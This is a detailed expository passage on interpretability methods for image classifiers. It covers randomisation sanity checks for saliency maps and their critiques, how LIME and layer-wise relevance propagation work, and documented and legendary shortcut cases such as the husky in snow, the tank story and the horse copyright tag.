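*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several of these maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The edge detector uses no network or training, yet its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps. So a sensible-looking map is no evidence that the method has used anything the network learned.

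Their randomisation test replaced a trained network's learned weights with small random ones, starting at the output layer and moving down a layer at a time until nothing learned was left. They made the maps again after each step. For Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. In a variant, they randomised each layer separately and left all the others intact. They also tested two small networks, one with convolutions and one without, on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small pictures of clothes in Fashion-MNIST.

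They compared each new map with the original using three measures. Spearman rank correlation ranks each map's pixels by importance score, using either the signed scores or their absolute values, and compares the two rankings. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch. The third measure compares the directions of local edges, using histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). All three should be near 0 for unrelated maps. Comparing gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise gave averages within 0.002 of zero.

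The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed as the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed almost the same. Integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input fell in between. A viewer could still make out the bird in their maps after many steps, and the rank correlation stayed high when signs were ignored. When signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a critical review, therefore counts only two methods as fully passing.

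Even those two verdicts depend somewhat on the measure. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 remained very similar to the originals, as did the maps from the two methods that failed. Adebayo and colleagues still passed Grad-CAM based on the other evidence. Its SSIM scores may be high simply because coarse, smooth maps can't differ as much from one another.

Adebayo and colleagues took an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays and made a guided backpropagation map for one X-ray. They then randomised every weight and made the map again. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor who used such a map to check the trained network would have seen the same picture from a network that had learned nothing.

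In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues instead shuffled the labels of the training images and trained small networks until they reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks had memorised their training images and did no better than guessing on new ones. The maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still gave most of a handwritten 0 positive importance, and integrated gradients still showed its shape. The test used only images of digits and clothes, where the object is almost the only thing in the picture.

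### Why an untrained network still draws the outline

The structure of a convolutional network is enough to produce edges. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 by 3 filter w, which slides over a grey image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient for pixel (i, j) is

Σ_k Σ_l a_(i+k, j+l) w_kl, with k and l running from −1 to 1,

where a is 1 at positions where the filter is active and 0 elsewhere. A pixel's importance score therefore depends only on which of the nine positions around it are active. In an evenly coloured area that pattern is the same everywhere, so every pixel gets the same score. At an edge the pattern changes.

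The same thing happens in one dimension, which is easier to calculate. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, with the 1s and 5s continuing on either side, and a filter has the arbitrary weights −2, 1 and 0.5. On the dark stretch the filter gives −2 + 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, which becomes 0. On the bright stretch it gives −2.5, which also becomes 0. It is active only at the fourth and fifth pixels, where it gives 1.5 and 5.5. The gradient is −2, −1, 1.5 and 0.5 for the third to sixth pixels and 0 for all others, so the map marks the edge even though the filter is untrained.

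Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that a similar principle may apply to deep networks, which are harder to analyse, but the way guided backpropagation works makes this plausible. Each first-layer filter that responded to the photograph sends a copy of its pattern back to the pixels, multiplied by the signal from the layer above. With ordinary backpropagation and random weights, some of these signals are positive and others negative, and the result looks like noise. Guided backpropagation lets only the positive signals through. Since a filter responds only where the photograph resembles its pattern, the copies then add up to a rough redrawing of the photograph. Nie, Zhang and Patel, in a theoretical analysis that Adebayo and colleagues cite, also found that guided backpropagation partly recovers the input.

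Integrated gradients keeps the outline because, with a black baseline, its formula multiplies the averaged gradient by the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues checked this by multiplying an image by random numbers instead of a gradient, and the image's structure dominated the result. The effect is strongest for digits on a black background, where everything outside the digit is multiplied by zero.

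### Black pixels and lone digits

An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), claimed that random networks give maps similar to those of trained ones, both visually and by numerical measures. The first objection came from Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two inventors of integrated gradients. In a note on that paper, they traced the high similarity scores for integrated gradients on MNIST to two choices in the analysis.

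One was the black background, which makes up nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image. Integrated gradients gives black pixels a score of 0 whatever the network, and these shared zeros push up the rank correlation between any two maps once their signs are dropped. In a simulation with random vectors, the correlation passed 0.8 when only half of the entries were shared zeros. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was randomized and then stayed at about 0.4. Two sets of random numbers multiplied by the same digit correlate at 0.424, so the remaining similarity came from the digit.

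The other choice was to take the absolute values of the scores. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to 0, and parts of an image of an 8 flipped from positive to negative importance as the network lost what it had learned. The main paper by Adebayo and colleagues took up this point and reports the correlations with and without the signs. Sundararajan and Taly add that they haven't shown such maps to be trustworthy. Their defence is sound for the numbers, but it helps a viewer only if the map shows positive and negative scores in different colours. If the software displays absolute values, an untrained network's map can still look plausible.

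Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that trained and random networks may produce similar maps because of the task and its images, rather than a fault in the saliency method. An MNIST image contains nothing but a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should mark the digit, and a random network may also respond to it. The two maps would then agree even if the saliency method were perfect. Many ImageNet photographs may pose a similar problem because they show one large object in the middle.

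They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name the one that belonged to a fixed group of five classes, which it did with about 77% accuracy. In the examples they print, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both marked the object that determined the label, while the maps of a random network covered both objects.

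So guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. The evidence is example maps rather than similarity scores over many images. In these tasks the network had to ignore one whole object, which is encouraging because deciding whether a network uses the mole or the ruler is a similar problem. But these results don't make the bone X-ray map trustworthy, because a method that responds to training in one task may not in another. Yona and Greenfeld conclude only that both methods pass on suitable tasks, and that the test therefore gives no reason to prefer either.

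### Why noisy maps score well

Researchers used the test both to check whether methods respond to training and to rank them, with the least similar maps at the top, so small differences in similarity mattered. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which filled the deleted areas with a blur, gave nearly the opposite ranking. Guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients. Some of the team had helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation.

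Part of the explanation is noise. One factor in the SSIM formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If one of the maps is pure noise, the covariance is 0 on average, and the factor is close to its minimum size. A saliency method that ignored both the photograph and the network and printed random dots would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks vary so erratically from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise, which gives gradient maps an unearned advantage.

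The order of randomisation is another problem. When only the top layers are random, the lower layers still work as trained. If these lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above them can't make the output depend on the lake, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Strong responses in the lower layers also tend to stay influential. By Binder and colleagues' formula, a group of weak responses has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing an equally large group of strong ones after random weighting, if every strong response is at least ten times any weak one.

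Networks such as ResNets have skip connections, which carry information around a layer. Randomising one late layer of a ResNet-34 left many class scores strongly correlated with their old values. A faithful map should barely change when the network has barely changed, so a method whose map changed more would score better on the randomisation test but be less faithful.

These arguments count against partial randomisation, but not against the comparison with a fully random network. The deletion test does not settle which ranking is right either, since it relies on altered images, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. It probably also favours smooth maps, because it selects regions by their average score and averaging cancels noise. Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only as a yes-or-no check, without ranking the methods that pass. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites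 the test's shortcomings but does not follow this advice. It randomises only the last three layers of a VGG-16 network and takes lower similarity to mean stronger dependence on the learned weights.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test instead. Their smooth version of the test averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, and randomises the network from the bottom up. Gradient methods scored noticeably worse on this version. On a VGG-16 network, the largest gap between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on the SSIM scale, so noise accounted for some but not most of the difference.

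Their efficient version makes only two maps, one for the trained network and one for a fully random network. It sorts the importance scores of each map into bins and computes the entropy

ξ = −Σ_i p_i log p_i,

where p_i is the share of pixels in bin i. A method scores well if the entropy rises when the network becomes random, since a random network should give a more disordered map. This avoids SSIM and the question of layer order. It also reversed one of the best-known verdicts, placing guided backpropagation above its gradient-based competitors.

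The reversal is not conclusive. Entropy depends on how many pixels have each score, not on where those pixels are. If a map's bright patch moved from the dog to the sky, the entropy could stay the same, and the efficient version would register no change. In some settings, a map of random numbers also ranked slightly above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues measured the reliability of the tests on a scale from 0 to 1, by checking whether small disturbances left the results unchanged and large ones changed them. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the new versions scored between 0.53 and 0.74, a small improvement.

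The maps from all ten saliency methods in their experiments, including guided backpropagation, changed at least somewhat when the network became random, so every method technically passes the yes-or-no check that Binder and colleagues recommend. This is consistent with the bone X-ray example, because a computer can measure differences between maps that a doctor can't see.

### What a pass is worth

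*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the randomisation test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. Passing shows that a map depends on the weights in some way. A method could get the best possible score by using the network's weights as the starting value of a random number generator and printing the resulting noise. Changing one weight would change the whole map, but the map would contain no information about which pixels matter.

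The plain gradient passed the test of Adebayo and colleagues, but in the retraining test of Hooker and colleagues it did no better than a random choice of pixels. A map can also respond to training without responding to the particular thing a viewer cares about, as the cat-and-dog networks that never saw a watermark in training showed.

Failing this test is more informative than passing it, provided that the trained and untrained networks should use different parts of the picture. Anyone with access to the network can compare the two maps for a single photograph. If the trained network's map outlines a ruler beside a mole, and the map for a copy with random weights outlines it just as sharply, the outline is not evidence that the network learned anything about rulers.

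Vision transformers might behave differently, because they have no sliding filters beyond the first step. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) presents maps built from attention, the operation that mixes information between patches. In DeiT-small, a small transformer, these maps broke down as random weights replaced the learned ones, from the top block to the twelfth. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps from HiT, a transformer designed to be easier to interpret, also changed greatly under this test. Both methods passed, but these results don't establish that saliency maps for transformers are generally sound, because each paper tested its own method on its own choice of network, and the DeiT-small result rests on example pictures.

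*Playing the network backward* (2026) compares methods, including the perturbation methods LIME and Kernel SHAP, on two convolutional networks and the transformer ViT-B/16, using 565 photographs. On ViT-B/16 and VGG-16, the importance rankings from LIME and Kernel SHAP changed a great deal under randomisation, but the HOG correlation of their maps stayed at about 0.86. Both methods first divide the photograph into regions of similar colour, and the borders of those regions follow the edges in the photograph, whatever the network has learned. Someone who judged the maps by their shapes would see the same outlines for a random network, with different regions highlighted. Perturbation methods can therefore mislead viewers in the same way as guided backpropagation, even on a transformer.

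Appearance alone can also make a method that responds to training look like an edge detector. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces SEAMS, a method whose masks tend to follow edges, and compares its masks for a trained and a fully random network on 100 ImageNet photographs. The marked regions overlapped by only about 4% of their combined area. The correlation between the masks was 0.28, so some similarity remained, but the masks selected largely different parts of the same photographs.

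### The same network with shifted inputs

The randomisation test checks that the map changes when the network is changed. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested the opposite requirement, that the map should stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. They added a constant to the input data in a way that did not affect the model, and many saliency methods then gave misleading maps.

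A network with two pixels shows how this can happen. Let f(x) = 3x₁ + 3x₂, and let the first pixel be black and the second white, so x = (0, 1) and the output is 3. Now add 1 to every pixel value, so that black is 1 and white is 2, and subtract 6 from the output to compensate:

g(x) = 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 6.

The same picture is now written as (1, 2), and the output is still 3. The plain gradient is also still 3 for each pixel. But multiplying the gradient by the input gives (0, 3) for the first network and (3, 6) for the second. The black pixel's share of the total attribution rises from zero to a third, although both networks give the same output for every picture.

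Integrated gradients gives the same two sets of scores if the baseline is 0 both times. Its scores for the second network sum to 9, as the sum rule requires, because g(1, 2) − g(0, 0) = 3 − (−6) = 9. But 0 no longer represents black. With (1, 1) as the baseline, the scores return to (0, 3). *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, treats any change under such a shift as unwanted sensitivity. For integrated gradients, it would be fairer to blame the choice of baseline, but a user who downloads a network and keeps the software's default of zero may never notice the problem.

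People can also alter a saliency map almost at will while keeping the network's predictions practically the same, according to several demonstrations cited by Sarpong and Commey.

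## The husky in the snow

The faults of saliency maps would matter less if people could still use the maps to detect a bad model. The best-known evidence that they can is a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built it in *Why Should I Trust You?* to try out LIME, their new perturbation method. They deliberately gave it this flaw, though people often retell the story as an accident that LIME uncovered.

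### How LIME makes a map

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It imitates the network's behaviour around one photograph with a formula simple enough to read:

1. Cut the photograph into patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, typically about 100.
2. Make copies of the photograph, 1,000 by default, and hide a random set of patches in each.
3. Run the network on every copy.
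4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger if fewer patches are hidden.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the network's output from which patches are visible.
6. Highlight the patches with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

The linear model is g(z) = w₀ + Σ_j w_j z_j, where z_j is 1 if patch j is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The fit minimises

Σ_z π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g),

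where the sum runs over all copies, f(z) is the network's output for a copy, π(z) is the copy's weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made Ω infinite for any model with more than K non-zero coefficients, to keep the explanation short. Finding the best K patches exactly would take too long, so they first selected K patches with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fitted those patches by least squares.

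If all copies have the same weight, the coefficient has a simple meaning. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, showed that with enough copies it approaches

w_j = 2 × (average output when patch j is visible − average output overall).

If the network responds to either a ruler or an ink circle, its average output is 3/4. The output rises to 1 when the ruler is visible, so LIME gives the ruler a coefficient of 2 × (1 − 3/4) = 1/2. An irrelevant patch gets 0, which makes the map easier to read than one from RISE. But if the network needs both cues, the ruler's coefficient is still 2 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 1/2, so LIME can't distinguish the two networks any better than Shapley values can.

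### Settings that change the map

The kernel width ν controls how quickly the weights fall as more patches disappear. In the standard software, a copy with a share t of its patches hidden has the weight

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν²), with ν = 0.25.

This gives a weight of 0.98 to a copy with a tenth of its patches hidden, 0.50 to one with half hidden and 0.02 to one with nine tenths hidden. However, the software hides each patch with probability 1/2, so with 100 patches almost every copy has between 35 and 65 hidden. The map therefore describes how the network treats half-covered photographs, although the "local" in LIME's name refers to behaviour near the original photograph. A narrower kernel only reweights the same copies, so the fit depends on the few that happen to have the most patches visible, and chance has more influence on the map.

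More patches give finer detail but can make the coefficients too small and similar to tell the patches apart. Garreau and Mardaoui found that if a network responds to a shape only when all of it is visible, and the shape is spread over p patches, each patch gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1), or 1/2 for two patches and 1/8 for four. In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) tried different numbers of patches on a photograph that a network labelled "hyena" with 99% probability. With 50 patches, the map picked out some regions. With 200, the coefficients were tiny and nearly equal, because the output hardly varied among the half-covered copies. They propose sampling the same number of copies for each number of hidden patches. Ribeiro and colleagues had described a similar approach in 2016, but the standard software works differently.

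The patch borders matter too. *LIMEcraft* (2021) points out that one patch can contain parts of different objects, especially in medical images. Those parts then share a single coefficient.

By default, the software fills a hidden patch with the patch's own average colour. Garreau and Mardaoui warn that an important patch can then score close to zero if it already resembles its fill. A patch of snow, for example, would be filled with white. Ribeiro and colleagues used grey instead, which removes the snow.

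### Twenty photographs and 27 students

For the husky experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues hand-picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran the photographs through an already trained Inception network and used the values from an early layer to train a logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum into a probability. Early layers mostly respond to edges and colours, so the classifier had little information about what makes an animal a wolf. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that a large network trained on many photographs would make the same mistake.

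"Why Should I Trust You?" reports that on 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The paper gives no counts for this and doesn't report adding snow to a photograph or removing it. Since a light background was enough, the classifier probably didn't distinguish snow from other light backgrounds.

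The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no maps. The classifier was right about eight, but it had labelled one husky in the snow "wolf" and one wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME maps and answered again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent.

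| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 of the 15 students who had missed the snow named it after seeing the maps. That is a large change in a small group, but some of it may have come from looking at the same ten photographs twice. A control group that looked twice without maps would have shown how much. The students also saw no maps for a reliable classifier, so nobody knows how many would have blamed the background there too.

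Ribeiro and colleagues "trained this bad classifier intentionally" to see whether people would detect the problem. The result shows that people with some training can recognise a strong, familiar flaw when a map highlights it. Finding an unexpected shortcut is harder, and later user studies tested that separately.

In a bachelor's thesis, *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, van Busschbach (2023) repeated the experiment on a smaller scale, without the students. The classifier was trained on the raw colours in photographs of ten wolves in snow and ten huskies without snow, and it labelled seven of ten test photographs correctly. It labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, and LIME highlighted mainly the snow. The highlighted patches changed with the random seed, the number of copies, and whether hidden patches were grey or black, but the snow was still recognisable as the cue.

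When the photograph showed a husky without snow, covering patches with grey could not add any, so the classifier labelled every copy "husky" and every coefficient was zero. The lack of snow had probably decided the label, but a method that only hides parts of an image can't show the effect of something missing from it.

### How the flaw became an accident

*Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019), a review by researchers at Google Health and DeepMind, calls the husky story a "classic example" and tells it under a heading about accidentally fitting confounders, which are factors that happen to occur with the label. The review cites the LIME paper but doesn't mention that the LIME researchers chose the photographs to create the problem. It also says that the dogs usually appeared on grass, while the LIME paper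 says only that the husky photographs had no snow.

Even a University of California, Irvine, report on a talk by Singh, a co-author of the paper, gives this wrong version of the story. According to the report, one of his students built a classifier within a few hours, and it "seemed to work—at first". Singh may have told it that way for effect, or the writer may have left out the explanation.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, found another version of the husky story, from 2017, that treats the flaw as accidental. He was researching an older story for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. In a common version of that older story, the US Army trains a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network does perfectly on photographs held back from training, then fails on a new set. Someone then notices that all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny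 days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

Branwen collected dozens of versions, which contradict one another on almost every detail. In some, the photos with tanks were taken on sunny days. In others, the cue is the angle of the shadows or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. In some, the network distinguishes American tanks from Russian ones. The date ranges from the 1960s to the Gulf War. The earliest printed version Branwen found is in a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, in which they call the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus repeated it without that word in a book the same year.

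None of the versions leads back to an original study. The closest thing to a source is a 2013 email from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled that about 50 years earlier he had attended a talk on a network that detected tanks, and had suggested from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He didn't claim that anyone had tested this. Branwen thinks the talk may have been about work by Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall, who in 1964 published a system for finding tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later wrote that the system worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports.

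Branwen concludes that the story probably never happened, and that people came to repeat a question from the audience as fact. The link between Fredkin's talk and Kanal's project is a guess, and a failed search can't rule out a lost or secret study. But an earlier report from Kanal's project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness, so that system is unlikely to be the one in the story.

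### What a documented case needs

Both stories are plausible, so people repeat them without checking. For a case to count as documented, someone with access to the model and its data should have published an account that explains how the cue got into the data, who noticed it and how, and what evidence besides the saliency map shows that the model relied on it. Ideally, that evidence comes from an intervention and includes numbers.

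Unlike the tank story, the husky study has a first-hand account. It works as a test with a deliberately planted flaw, but it is not evidence that such flaws arise by accident.

Branwen quotes an intermediate case from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich. His team photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time, and different bubbles formed on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but Dietterich says a saliency map revealed that it was "reading the bubble patterns". This is a first-hand account of a real accident with a clear cause. However, the quoted passage gives no accuracy figures and no test on photographs with the bubbles removed, so the conclusion rests on the map.

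The LIME paper contains a better documented accident, although it involves text. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on a standard collection of posts from online discussion groups to sort them into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94.0% of the test posts, but LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

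In a blog post, *LIME*, Ribeiro tests a similar classifier by deleting words from its input. For one post it classified, LIME gave the words "Host" and "NNTP" coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12 towards atheism. Deleting both lowered the probability of "Atheism" from 0.57 to about 0.31, as expected from the sum of their coefficients.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested the original classifier on 819 websites about each subject, and it classified only 57.3% of them correctly. They trained a second classifier after removing many of the misleading words. It did worse than the first on the discussion posts, at 88.6%, but reached 69.0% on the websites. Websites differ from discussion posts in many ways, which may explain part of the first classifier's drop. But both classifiers were tested on the same websites, so the second one's lead of almost 12 percentage points is good evidence that the misleading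 words had made the first less accurate there.

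## The horse and the photographer's watermark

In 2015, a mostly Berlin-based team used a saliency map to discover that a classifier recognised some horse photographs by a copyright tag in the corner. Nobody had planted the tag. To test the classifier, the researchers later removed the tag from a horse photograph and added it to a picture of a car. This classifier was not a deep neural network, but the study also included one, whose predictions hardly depended on the tag.

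### Passing the output back through the layers

The map came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method introduced by Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP treats the class score as an amount to divide up. The output unit starts with the whole score and divides it among the units in the layer below. Each of those divides its share among the units below it, and so on down to the pixels. The method's name for these amounts is relevance, and the relevance that reaches a pixel is its importance score. The total should stay the same in every layer:

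f(x) = Σ_j R_j (upper layer) = Σ_i R_i (lower layer) = Σ_p R_p (pixels).

Suppose unit i has activity a_i and a connection of weight w_ij to unit j. It contributes z_ij = a_i w_ij to unit j, and all such contributions add up to z_j. The simplest rule divides the relevance of j in proportion:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) R_j.

If a unit has relevance 2 and its two inputs contribute 3 and −1, which sum to 2, the inputs receive 3/2 × 2 = 3 and −1/2 × 2 = −1. This works badly when the contributions nearly cancel. If they were 3 and −2.9, their sum would be 0.1, and the inputs would receive 60 and −58.

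The epsilon rule prevents such explosions by enlarging the denominator:

R_i = Σ_j [z_ij / (z_j + ε × sign(z_j))] R_j.

With ε = 1, the nearly cancelling inputs receive about 5.5 and −5.3, but some relevance disappears on the way. The alpha-beta rule divides positive and negative contributions separately:

R_i = Σ_j [α × z_ij⁺/z_j⁺ − β × z_ij⁻/z_j⁻] R_j,

where z_j⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions and z_j⁻ the sum of the negative ones. If both kinds are present, the total stays the same as long as α − β = 1. (Some papers write a plus sign before β and make β negative, which gives the same rule.) For the unit with contributions of 3 and −1, the rules give:

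| Rule | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 2 | −0.67 | 1.33 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| In proportion to absolute size | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Bach and colleagues use a rule like the last one to warn that conservation doesn't guarantee a meaningful map. The rule preserves the total exactly, but it gives a positive score to the second input, which lowered the output. Several quite different maps can also satisfy conservation for the same network and photograph.

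With any rule based on a_i w_ij, an input of zero receives nothing. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, ran into this with the black backgrounds of video games, and used a rule for the lowest layer that depends only on the weights. (Sebastian Lapuschkin and Sebastian Bach are the same person.)

### A tag in the corner

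*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compares two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 classes, such as horse, boat and sheep. The first is a Fisher vector classifier, an older design. It describes small patches of a photograph by the directions of their edges and compares these descriptions with 256 typical ones from the training photographs. It then summarises the differences for the whole photograph and for seven parts of it, and a linear classifier turns the summary into a score for each class. The second is a convolutional network trained on ImageNet and then adapted to the PASCAL classes.

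The researchers measured average precision, which is 100% if a classifier ranks every photograph of a class above all the others. The network did much better on sheep, scoring 74% to the Fisher vector classifier's 50%. On horses they were almost level, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. There was no sign in these scores that the two used different cues for horses.

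For one horse photograph, the network's map highlighted the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's map assigned almost all the importance to the bottom left corner. The researchers looked closely at that corner and found a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had similar tags at the bottom, and these came from the same online archive of horse pictures. Researchers had used the dataset as a benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the tags.

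*Analyzing Classifiers* reports that removing the tag completely changed the Fisher vector classifier's map but hardly affected the network's. The later paper by Lapuschkin and colleagues reports that without the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's prediction stayed virtually the same. The later paper also adds a test in which the researchers placed a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse, but it detected one when they added the tag.

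The car test is the stronger of the two. Removing the tag could have lowered the score because the retouched corner looked odd, although the network's steady prediction makes that less likely. An odd-looking corner wouldn't explain why the classifier labelled a car as a horse. The tag also pushed the score towards "horse", as expected if the classifier had learned to associate the tag with horses.

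Both papers print only a few such examples. For broader evidence, Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the test set's horse photographs into those with and without the tag. The Fisher vector classifier recognized a considerably larger share of the tagged horses, while the tag made little difference to the network's results. The comparison didn't involve adding or removing tags, so photographs from one archive might have been easier to classify for other reasons, though the network should then have done better on them too.

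Besides the tag, the classifier used riders and the hurdles at horse shows as cues for horses. It could not have reached an average precision of 80% with the tag alone, because about four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag. For boats it relied mostly on the water. When the researchers gave it a photograph of a shipwreck on land, it predicted "aeroplane". For the network, the outline of the wreck was still evidence of a boat.

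Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference between the two classifiers. The Fisher vector classifier summarises parts of the photograph separately, so a tag that always appears in the same corner affects the same few numbers. It also learned only from the small PASCAL collection, whereas the network had already learned about animals from ImageNet, which has classes for zebras and sorrel horses. The comparison is also less clean because the Fisher vector classifier learned from the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC and the network from the 2012 edition. If tags were rarer in the later edition, the network had less opportunity to learn the shortcut. The horse case is therefore weak evidence that deep networks resist such cues.

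### Sorting hundreds of maps

Researchers call this kind of shortcut a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching his trainer's reactions. Finding one by looking at maps individually takes a lot of time and luck. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the maps of many photographs into groups:

1. Make an LRP map for every photograph of a class.
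2. Shrink each map to the same small grid, 20 by 20 cells in their experiments.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it.
4. Use the links to work out how many separate groups there are.
5. Have a person look at the groups and decide what the maps in each have in common.

The fourth step uses a matrix L = D − W. An entry in W is 1 if two maps are linked and 0 otherwise, and D lists each map's number of links. The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of completely separate groups. For example, if there are four maps, A to D, and only A and B are linked and C and D are linked, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins B to C, the eigenvalues become 0, about 0.1, 2 and about 2.1. Strictly, there is now only one group, but the large gap after the second eigenvalue still shows that there are two clusters. Real maps usually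 have such weak links, so SpRAy uses the gap to estimate the number of clusters.

The analysis found four strategies in the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps. One group of maps marked a horse and rider, and another marked hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two groups marked the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The method probably separated these two because it compares maps cell by cell, and shrinking photographs of different shapes to the same grid puts the tag in different cells. A shortcut that appeared in a different place in each photograph might not form a group.

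Sorting the photographs didn't reveal the tag groups, because the tag covers very few pixels. The deep network's horse maps formed one large group. But SpRAy uncovered a shortcut in the network's aeroplane maps that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps of all 20 classes by eye. The network needs square pictures, so the software had filled the empty strips beside each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. Around aeroplanes, these strips were mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use them, a shortcut as arbitrary as the copyright tag. When the researchers changed how the software filled the strips, the network's output changed strongly, so an intervention supports this finding too.

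Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy under harder conditions, with little data and a misleading cue in almost every example of a class. Many methods for repairing a network require information about which photographs contain the cue, so Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to identify them. It worked poorly when the cue was complex or when very few photographs broke the pattern, and those are the photographs a repair needs most. SpRAy may therefore work less well in medicine, where data are often scarce and unbalanced, than it did on the horses.

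### Watermarks that mean nothing to the network

The interventions show that the Fisher vector classifier used the tag, but not that a bright watermark on a map usually means the model has learned to use it. Clark and colleagues tested that claim with their cat and dog photographs. Their test photographs came in pairs that were identical except for the watermark. For each map, they divided the average importance of the watermarked pixels by the average importance of all pixels.

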